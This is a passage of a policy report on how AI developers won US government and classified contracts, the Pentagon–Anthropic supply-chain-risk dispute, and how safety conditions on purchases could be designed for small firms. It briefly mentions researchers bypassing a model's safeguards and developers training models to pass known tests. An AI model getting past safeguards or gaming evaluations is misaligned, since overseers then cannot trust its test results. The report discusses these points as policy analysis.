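Anthropic's regular price for Claude for Government is $60 per user a month, so an agency with 1,000 users would normally pay $720,000 a year. A developer with billions of dollars from investors can forgo that revenue to win a customer, but a small competitor can't. The competitor would also struggle to persuade an agency to pay a fair price when the alternative costs $1.

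The discounts were temporary. Anthropic's offer ran to August 10, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, and Google's to September 30. OpenAI has since moved to a deal with no per-user fee and half off eligible usage. By the time a discount ends, an agency may have trained its staff on the product and built it into their work, so dropping it could be expensive.

These deals settled price and contract but not security approval. Several people told FedScoop that the low prices seemed meant to push agencies to speed up their internal approvals. Google announced its deal while it was still working out how FedRAMP's rules applied to the new platform as a whole. GSA said the agreement with xAI, the developer of Grok, offered agencies a later upgrade to versions that meet FedRAMP and defense requirements.

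Political support could also matter. GSA's reseller offering included xAI and then dropped it, and the White House told GSA to put it back.

### From military chatbots to classified networks

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that these prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the department's classified networks. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, sued to get more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

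A large contract didn't guarantee quick access even to unclassified military systems. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a collection of AI tools for its staff, with Gemini in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok were added almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Google probably got in first because its cloud was already approved. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users in its first five months, before ChatGPT and Grok were available there.

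Claude was the first of the AI developers' models to run on classified networks. It ran inside Maven, a military system from the contractor Palantir. Anthropic says customers can also use Claude in the Amazon cloud region built for Secret data. In both cases, another company had already built an approved system and could add Claude to it.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced direct agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

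Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some of the eight companies in the announcement had contracts while others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that the department didn't answer a request for more information, so it was unclear which companies had full authorization. The table shows what is public about each developer.

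| Developer | Known position on classified networks | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude was in use before the May 2026 agreements; the Pentagon has since been removing it | Palantir's Maven and Amazon's Secret cloud |
| OpenAI | Military users have ChatGPT in Maven | Palantir's Maven and a direct contract |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Military users have Grok in Maven | Palantir's Maven and a direct agreement |
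| Google and Reflection | Agreements cover Secret and more highly classified networks, with no start date announced | Direct agreements |
| Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle | Same agreements, with no start date announced | Direct agreements |

The May announcement also didn't say whose facility clearance each company would use. If cleared employees at Palantir or Amazon run the model, the developer's engineers may never need to see classified information. Anthropic could therefore have supplied Claude to Maven without its own clearance, although it may have had one. A developer is more likely to need its own clearance for a direct contract to build military tools, because its engineers would probably work with classified data.

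In July 2026, Senator Warren's office complained that the Defense Department had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). By September, the government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks to The Intercept, but not the equivalent documents for the other developers.

### How easily a host can replace a model

Claude's early lead didn't last. By September 10, the Pentagon was about 90 percent done moving classified work from Claude to other models, and it had finished moving the Maven work months earlier, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own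 department's decision, so his account of users' preferences isn't neutral.

The switch shows that Palantir held the stronger position, since it kept its approved platform and its customer while the models inside the platform changed. A developer that enters through a partner can start sooner, but the government can replace it without replacing the partner. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model and now wanted several, which makes each developer easier to replace.

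### A smaller firm and an open model

Presage Technologies, a much smaller AI firm than OpenAI, sells software that measures vital signs without touching the patient. It completed the FedRAMP process in 62 days by working with a host, Knox Systems, according to *Presage, Knox Gain FedRAMP Authorization for Vital Sign Tech* (Jamison, 2026). That is less than half the time between ChatGPT's priority listing and its first certification. The comparison isn't exact, because Presage used an already approved platform, while OpenAI was seeking approval for its own service. Still, a small firm without fame or priority could get through quickly if it could afford a host's fee, which Larkfield could not.

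A developer can avoid even that burden by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The government or a contractor can then install it on an approved system without the developer's help. In November 2024, the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open Llama 3 model adapted for national security work and offered through Scale AI's own platform. Scale AI handled the cloud approval and the work in secure rooms so that Meta didn't have to, and it could charge the customer.

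Reflection also makes open models, according to DW, but it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. An agreement lets a developer sell support and custom work instead of leaving others to profit from its model. Reflection shows that a startup can get an agreement, though it had backing from NVIDIA, another of the eight companies.

### What made entry fast

Using an approved host seems to have helped AI developers enter these markets more than anything else. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, Gemini was first onto GenAI.mil with Google's own cloud as its host, and Presage obtained FedRAMP authorization through Knox. In each case, reviewers had examined most of the system before the AI product was added.

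Official priority mattered most for developers that wanted their own certification. ChatGPT joined the priority list almost exactly a year before FedRAMP opened Class C applications to everyone. Priority probably also explains much of why Perplexity was certified before many far larger software companies.

Size alone was not enough. Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers but has no 20x certification, and OpenAI waited months to join GenAI.mil despite a contract worth up to $200 million. But size helped developers meet the other conditions. Large developers could afford the $1 offers and attract cloud partners, and their size made agencies familiar with their products. That familiarity then counted as demand under FedRAMP's rules. The developers that agencies already used were mostly large, so the effect of prior use can't be separated cleanly from the effect of size.

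## Safety and security conditions on government AI purchases and classified cooperation

The AI developers that reached federal customers first had approved hosts, official priority or both. The government could also make access depend on a safety condition, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. The way the government applies the condition would largely determine how many developers it shuts out.

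### Four ways to apply a condition

The table runs from the instrument that excludes the fewest developers to the one that excludes the most.

| Instrument | What it does | Position of a developer that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Sets duties for whichever company wins | Can win, but must then comply or risk losing the contract |
| Scoring or price preference | Gives compliant bidders an advantage | Can still win with a better or cheaper offer |
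| Minimum qualification | Limits the competition to compliant bidders | Cannot win at any price |
| Exclusive access | Gives chosen developers secret information or the use of secure facilities | Cannot buy a substitute anywhere else |

The federal HUBZone program, which helps small firms in mostly poorer areas, is a precedent for price preferences. In an open competition, the government adds 10 percent to a large company's price before comparing it with a HUBZone firm's. A large company's $10 million bid counts as $11 million, so a HUBZone firm that bids $10.8 million wins if price decides the contest. The government then pays $10.8 million, which is $800,000 more than it would have paid without the preference. If the HUBZone firm had bid $11.2 million, the large company would have won and received $10 million.

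The preference can add at most $1 million to the cost of this purchase. A minimum qualification has no such limit, because it would exclude the large company even if the only qualified bidder charged $20 million.

The HUBZone preference helps only small firms, but a safety preference would help any developer that could prove it met the standard. Suppose the proof costs $600,000. A 10 percent preference is worth up to $1 million against a $10 million bid, so a developer might pay for the proof to win that one contract. Against a $1 million bid, the preference is worth at most $100,000. A company like Larkfield, which competes for small contracts, would need to win at least six of that size to recover the cost.

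The HUBZone preference has also long excluded the award of Multiple Award Schedule contracts, because GSA accepts every fairly priced offer for them. Agencies buy Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT through that schedule, so a safety preference copied from HUBZone would miss some of the most important AI sellers.

### What federal rules now ask of AI suppliers

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 cover AI in general. M-25-21 tells agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 tells them to favor American AI and avoid depending on a single vendor.

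A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It carries out a presidential order that requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies so that new contracts include these principles, and to set up a way for staff to report model answers that violate them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

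Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, basic documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to give feedback, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An established developer probably has most of this already. Agencies may also ask how a company trained and evaluated its model, but OMB says they should avoid demanding the model's weights, which a thief could use to copy it.

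M-26-04 is therefore a fairly weak safety condition. It mainly requires documents and lets agencies decide whether to look at a developer's test results. Hickok (2026) criticized it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. CMMC's record gives some support to the first criticism, since defense contractors have doubted the accuracy of their own security scores.

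*White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists several exceptions. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, models that agencies acquire under a free open-source license, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It also suggests that agencies adjust their demands to the vendor's circumstances. This is the closest it comes to relief for small firms, whose burden will depend on how individual contracting officers read the suggestion.

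Larkfield's repair predictions don't come from a language model, so M-26-04 wouldn't affect its product unless Larkfield added a chatbot. But agencies can go further than OMB. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) made its own version mandatory for contracts that involve the use of AI or automation, a category that seems broad enough to cover Larkfield.

GSA's first draft of a separate contract clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered every GSA contract for AI capabilities. It would have banned foreign AI components and given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for language models from US companies and pulled back from the broad license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).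 It also proposed to cap what a contractor might owe for shutting a system down, and to give contractors written notice and time to fix a breach before ending their contracts. These protections would cover companies of any size but matter most to firms that a single large claim could bankrupt.

Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the clause because it might exclude open-source AI. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final version made some of the changes industry wanted and took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a deviation, which lets the agency use the clause in new contracts before completing a formal rulemaking. As of late November, that rulemaking was still to come.

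One part of the final clause has clear value for safety. A contractor that changes its model must notify the agency and let it test the successor. This gives the agency some protection against a new model that behaves worse than the one it approved. Because the agency does the testing, a small developer doesn't have to pay an outside assessor. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this arrangement.

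### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records both sides' reasons. Anthropic thought that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

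The department had worked with Anthropic under the same two restrictions for some time. While those restrictions were in force, DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

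Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3 under two different laws. The next day, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic about the contract and said "we are very close here".

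### Two courts, two results

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because each law has its own review process. The rulings conflict on several points:

| Question | District court, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A procurement law that covers defense systems | A broader supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | No, it cannot access or shut down a model it has delivered | Yes, by shaping each new version through training |
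| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system | No, only what the company does |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She left the department free to choose another supplier.

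According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court was divided. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but found that the department couldn't keep using old versions of Claude forever, so it would always depend on Anthropic's next round of training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

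I find the majority's concern less persuasive given the evidence in the district court. The department and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before they approve it for use, and they can keep running the old one if the new one fails. Testing can't find every problem in Claude or in other developers' models. The government conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

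On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favored the executive branch. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

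### How access can be used against safety limits

The proposals to reward safe developers assume that the government will want developers to be safer. In this dispute, the government used access to make a developer drop two safety limits. An official who can award contracts to developers for restricting dangerous uses can also withhold contracts until developers remove those restrictions.

Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being declared a national security threat itself. Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is a litigant's phrase, but the majority's reasoning would be hard to confine to one company because every developer shapes its next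 model through training.

The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Elected officials, not software companies, are accountable for military decisions, and a commander needs to know that a tool won't refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation. These are good reasons for the department to insist on its own contract terms and buy elsewhere if a vendor rejects them, but much weaker reasons to stop a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work.

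A developer finds it harder to refuse the government when it has more to lose. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the government made more benefits, including clearances and intelligence, depend on its approval, it would have more to take away from a developer that wouldn't give up a safety limit.

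### Testing models for cyber and nuclear risks

The government and AI developers also cooperate on testing, some of it classified. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic's work on nuclear risks shows why a developer might need access to secrets. Its staff can't easily tell which questions about nuclear physics would help someone build a bomb, because much of the relevant information is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration knows, but it didn't have a language model of its own to study. Its experts tested Claude and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported in August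 2025 that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests.

Each side gained something it could not have produced alone, and the public gained a safer product. But the Pentagon dispute over weapons and surveillance then disrupted this cooperation. After Trump's February order, the nuclear administration, which helps keep AI from spreading nuclear secrets, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and issued stop-work orders to the company.

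Cybersecurity cooperation continued even though the Pentagon still officially considered Anthropic a supply chain risk. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos that month.

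In June, Trump signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported on July 1 that participation is voluntary and that the framework was not yet fully developed. Developers had good reason to volunteer, because on June 12 the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic said the ban forced it to withdraw both models for everyone, and the restrictions lasted more than two weeks.

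When the government relented, it let Anthropic release Fable 5 widely but limited the more powerful Mythos 5 to US organizations it had approved. At the administration's request, OpenAI also temporarily restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers.

Such lists can exclude software companies as well as AI developers. Suppose a rival of Larkfield's is on the list and Larkfield is not. The rival could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in its code before applying to FedRAMP, while Larkfield would have to use a weaker tool or pay consultants. Security is a reasonable argument for a short list, since the same model could help criminals. But a government that favors large, familiar organizations when it draws up the list would make their products safer and leave small suppliers further behind.

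### Proposals to reward safer developers

Some authors want a more explicit bargain, in which developers accept a standard and the government gives them something valuable in return.

The best case for a security condition on classified cooperation concerns the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways to steal them and five levels of protection. It concludes that a company could not reach the highest level, which should withstand the most capable governments, without help from the national security community. Intelligence agencies may know of methods that no private security team has seen. They have reason to share this knowledge only with companies that can protect it, so some condition on access is unavoidable.

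In *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, a report for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta (2024) proposed a different reward for developers. The government would speed up permits and power for AI data centers in special zones and expect strong security in return. A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't, but faster access to power could make up for the lost time.

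President Biden adopted a version of this bargain in a January 2025 order. Companies that leased federal land for AI data centers would have had to meet security requirements and evaluate the national security risks of models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before anyone could tell whether the bargain worked.

Section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires and to apply them to contractors. The standards must build on existing schemes such as CMMC, so AI developers could face the same dispute over who should check compliance.

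The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require testing rather than reward it. Developers of the most powerful models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program, which would include classified tests, before releasing those models. The bill has not become law. A universal requirement would at least prevent officials from choosing which developers to favor, but it would also make badly designed tests harder to avoid.

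Critics worry that large developers will shape any standard they have to meet. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and 15 of them described companies influencing regulation by setting the agenda. Interviews can't measure how often companies succeed. Classified testing would make their influence harder to detect, because rivals and outside researchers couldn't examine the tests or find out who had proposed them.

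Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licensing AI developers could protect established firms from competition. A costly condition for receiving government contracts or intelligence could do the same, because meeting it would take a much larger share of a startup's revenue than of an established developer's. Yet the startup might pose less danger, especially if its models are too weak to interest a foreign government.

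A developer that publishes its model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, can't comply with a rule against letting anyone copy them, however much it spends. If the government reserved classified cooperation for developers that keep their weights secret, it would also exclude open-weight developers from help with cyber and nuclear testing. They may need that help most, because they can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

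## Designing a safety condition that small AI developers can meet

An official drafting a safety condition must decide which developers it binds, what they must prove, who checks the proof and what happens when a check goes wrong. FedRAMP and facility clearances offer experience with each decision, though some of it is limited. Below, "evidence" marks a step that one of the programs has tried in some form, with known results. "Some evidence" means the results are few or one-sided, and "inference" means the step rests on reasoning alone.

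### 1. Name the harm (inference)

The term "AI safety" is too broad to define a duty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. An official should choose from these groups and name specific risks, such as the theft of a model that can break into well-defended networks.

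What an assessor needs depends on the harm being checked for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, the number of queries and the computing power. More queries and computing power helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Catching a developer that reported false answers depended mainly on seeing the model's inner layers. If the safety condition doesn't name a harm, developers may give access the assessor doesn't need or pay for tests that can't find the problem.

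CMMC had a similar problem with inconsistent labels for controlled information. A narrow condition will miss dangers nobody foresaw, but officials can add a new harm when they renew it. A vague condition lets officials decide case by case whom to punish, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that they may punish a developer for keeping a safety limit.

### 2. Decide whether to restrict the benefit at all (inference)

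FedRAMP required cloud services to have sponsors for years, even though an assessment alone gave nobody access to federal data. An official designing a safety condition should ask what would go wrong if a developer received the benefit without meeting the condition. If the benefit is secret threat intelligence, the developer could leak it. If it is a contract to summarize public documents, very little would go wrong, so a contract clause or a price preference would be enough.

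Brundage and colleagues argue for a tougher approach, in which agencies would require outside audits before buying AI, especially for health and defense. Careful developers pay for precautions while careless ones make the same claims for less, so a government that buys from either puts the careful ones at a disadvantage. A price preference partly addresses this concern because it pays developers for proof of their precautions without excluding those that lack it. Exclusion makes sense for uses in which a single failure could do serious or permanent damage.

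### 3. Match the duty to the danger (some evidence)

FedRAMP and CMMC both require more of companies that handle more sensitive data. Seven of the first eight full 20x certifications were at the lower Class A level, so companies evidently use a lower level when one is available. However, Class A also opened four weeks before the other classes.

The table compares a hypothetical safety condition that costs every developer $2 million a year with graded duties, which cost less for less capable models and less sensitive uses.

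| Federal AI sales | Uniform duty | Share of sales | Graded duty | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | 1% | $2 million | 1% |
| $10 million | $2 million | 20% | $0.3 million | 3% |
| $1 million | $2 million | 200% | $0.02 million | 2% |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of an advanced AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. At those prices, the middle firm could just afford a basic audit. The smallest firm couldn't afford any audit, so its duty would have to consist of a self-assessment and some automated tests. Automated tests also cost money, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running one widely used coding test now costs thousands of dollars for some models.

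The example works only if the smaller firms' systems are less dangerous. Suppose the firm with $1 million in sales has a model as dangerous as the large firm's, and that misuse would cause $100 million in damage. With no precautions, the chance of such misuse is 5 percent a year. The full duty cuts the chance to 1 percent, and the lightest duty cuts it only to 4 percent.

The full duty then prevents $4 million of expected damage a year at a cost of $2 million. The lightest duty prevents $1 million at a cost of $20,000. Holding the small firm to the lightest duty saves it $1.98 million but allows another $3 million of expected damage to the public. The firm should therefore face the full duty, even though it costs twice what the firm earns from federal sales. The government could pay for the assessment, let the firm work through a host that already meets the duty, or buy from someone else.

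Developers will also try to qualify for a lighter duty than they should. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes this incentive under the European Union's AI Act and cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Firms facing such costs have reason to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of it as they can. An official can limit this by letting the purchasing agency, which knows its own data, classify the use, and by measuring a model's capability with a short government test rather than a form the developer fills out.

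### 4. Let developers apply directly (some evidence)

FedRAMP's 20x route shows that a program can accept applications from companies without a sponsor. Astafan and colleagues made a similar proposal for facility clearances, in which DCSA would drop the sponsor's step, or separate it from the rest, and let the company submit the contract's security form itself. They estimated that this would save 15 to 30 business days. The change would reduce paperwork, but the company would still need a customer with classified work to fill in that form.

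A direct route doesn't help developers that can't read the rules. On August 1, 2026, the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but showed it only to selected companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

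The one good reason for secrecy is that a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. The government can prevent this by keeping the test questions secret while publishing the duty, the procedure and the pass mark.

An open route may also attract more applicants than reviewers can handle, as FedRAMP's first 20x pilot did, so it needs a budget for reviewers from the start.

### 5. Fund assessors and set deadlines for decisions (some evidence)

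CMMC had too few assessors for the companies that would have needed them, and AI has a similar shortage of auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* found that the supply of checks on AI systems in Britain also lags behind possible demand. These checks add an estimated £1.01 billion to the economy, a figure that covers much more than tests of the most capable models.

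Demand for those tests is about to rise. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that calls for an "independent external auditor" at each company (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, with no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. Small developers will probably have to wait behind them or pay more.

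*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. A $10 million contribution would buy 22 basic audits at $450,000 each, and the government could ask the fund to reserve some for small developers. The fund would also stop developers from choosing an assessor who depends on them for future work.

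Even with funding, developing experienced assessors takes time, and rushing to hire them could lower standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and accrediting assessors at several levels. The official also needs to define who counts as an assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't, so two companies could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the accord does leave the term undefined.

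Deadlines should bind the government as well as the applicant. Companies seeking a facility clearance face strict deadlines, while DCSA has only a target for its own work. Without enough staff, a deadline could make reviews less thorough, and FedRAMP sped up its final Rev5 review partly by checking less. If the government misses its deadline, the developer should get limited provisional access or its fee back, but never automatic approval.

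### 6. Accept evidence produced for other purposes (evidence)

Reusing security assessments has the best record of any step here, because FedRAMP has already spared providers many separate assessments this way. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed going further by letting agencies try cloud services for low-risk work based on outside security assessments. Class A now accepts a commercial SOC 2 report on the same principle.

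Some AI developers may soon have suitable evidence too. Desai describes a new product that combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A small developer that buys it to satisfy private customers shouldn't have to pay for the same tests again to sell to an agency.

A SOC 2 report shows whether a company controls access to its systems, but not whether its model would help somebody plan an attack. The official should accept the report as evidence of access control and test only whether the model would help with an attack. Old evidence is a bigger problem for AI than for most software because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A major change to the model should therefore trigger new tests of whatever the change affects, even if the report is only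 a month old.

### 7. Offer limited provisional access (some evidence)

DCSA's interim clearances are a precedent for provisional access. Astafan and colleagues praised BRIDGES, a pilot by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that connects small companies to classified research and helps fund them while they seek clearances. An AI developer with provisional access might serve up to 200 users for six months, without handling sensitive data, while an assessor works on the full review.

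With provisional access, agencies may come to depend on a product before its review ends, as they did with Microsoft's government cloud. Strict limits on users and data make this less likely, because an agency can end a small trial without much disruption. The agency should extend the trial only after the assessment is complete. Provisional access should never include secrets, since the government can't take them back if the developer later fails the assessment.

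### 8. Share secure testing space (inference)

Testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires classified information, and the developer has its own secrets to protect. A government testing site would let officials bring their questions and the developer bring its model without either side revealing its material to the other. A small developer couldn't afford to build such a site itself.

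The Pentagon's plan for mobile SCIFs applies the same idea to defense contractors. Nooks and MetaSCIF, two private companies that took part in the study by Astafan and colleagues, apply it too by offering ready-made classified workspaces. But a company that rents a room must still pay people to run its security program, and the study put a facility security officer's average salary at about $86,000 a year. A shared site for AI tests should therefore come with its own security staff.

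Collecting valuable models in one place would attract spies. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security among the main risks of any outside review. The site could reduce the danger by testing one model at a time and erasing each one afterwards. Eventually, cryptography may let both sides keep their secrets without such a site, but so far researchers have done this only with small models.

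### 9. Keep the power to refuse large suppliers (some evidence)

The Microsoft case suggests that a large supplier can get past a requirement that would stop a newcomer. If officials enforce a safety condition only against developers they can do without, it will protect large suppliers from competition and do little for safety.

Refusing a supplier may leave an agency without a tool it relies on, so agencies should act to prevent this before the purchase. They should finish the assessment before they give a model to most of their staff, keep a second supplier and avoid building systems that work with only one model. The Pentagon's switch from Claude to other models suggests that even a leading AI supplier can be replaced.

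Officials could refuse a developer as punishment for its safety limits, so a refusal should cite the harm named in the condition and the evidence that the developer failed to prevent it.

### 10. Publish costs and pass rates (some evidence)

To comply with its own statute, FedRAMP proposed collecting data on assessment costs, but it later dropped the plan. A lack of data also hurt DCSA's request for more inspectors.

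The government should publish the cost, waiting time and results for each size of company, and it should count developers that give up. Suppose 100 small developers start the process, 40 finish and 36 pass. The pass rate is 90 percent among those that finish but only 36 percent among those that start. Readers who saw only the higher rate would not know that 60 developers gave up, and would miss most of the barrier.

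Developers may object that their costs are confidential, particularly when there are so few applicants that readers could guess whose figures they are. Most of this problem would be solved by publishing costs as ranges and waiting until each group has at least five companies. Developers have also resisted disclosure of assessors' findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The condition should let a developer remove technical details from an assessor's report, but not unfavorable conclusions.

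### 11. Provide an appeal and an expiry date (inference)

Companies can protest to GAO about the terms of a contract competition, but they have no formal way to appeal when DCSA denies a facility clearance. Astafan and colleagues found that responses to a denial vary and that the company often has to start over. A small firm may not survive the delay. An appeal under an AI safety condition should let the firm correct the error and continue from where it stopped.

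Large developers can afford more lawyers and might use appeals to stay in the market after failing a test. To prevent this, the refusal should remain in force during the appeal, and a panel should decide within a fixed period, such as 60 days. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors before the assessor finishes the report, which would prevent many disputes.

The expiry date means officials must justify the condition again to keep it. A three-year term would allow time to collect data on costs and failures. Developers may hesitate to spend money on meeting a rule that could soon expire, so approvals should be able to remain valid after the rule ends. Existing Rev5 certifications will, in much the same way, remain valid after the deadline for new applications.

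### Where the comparison with cloud and clearance rules fails

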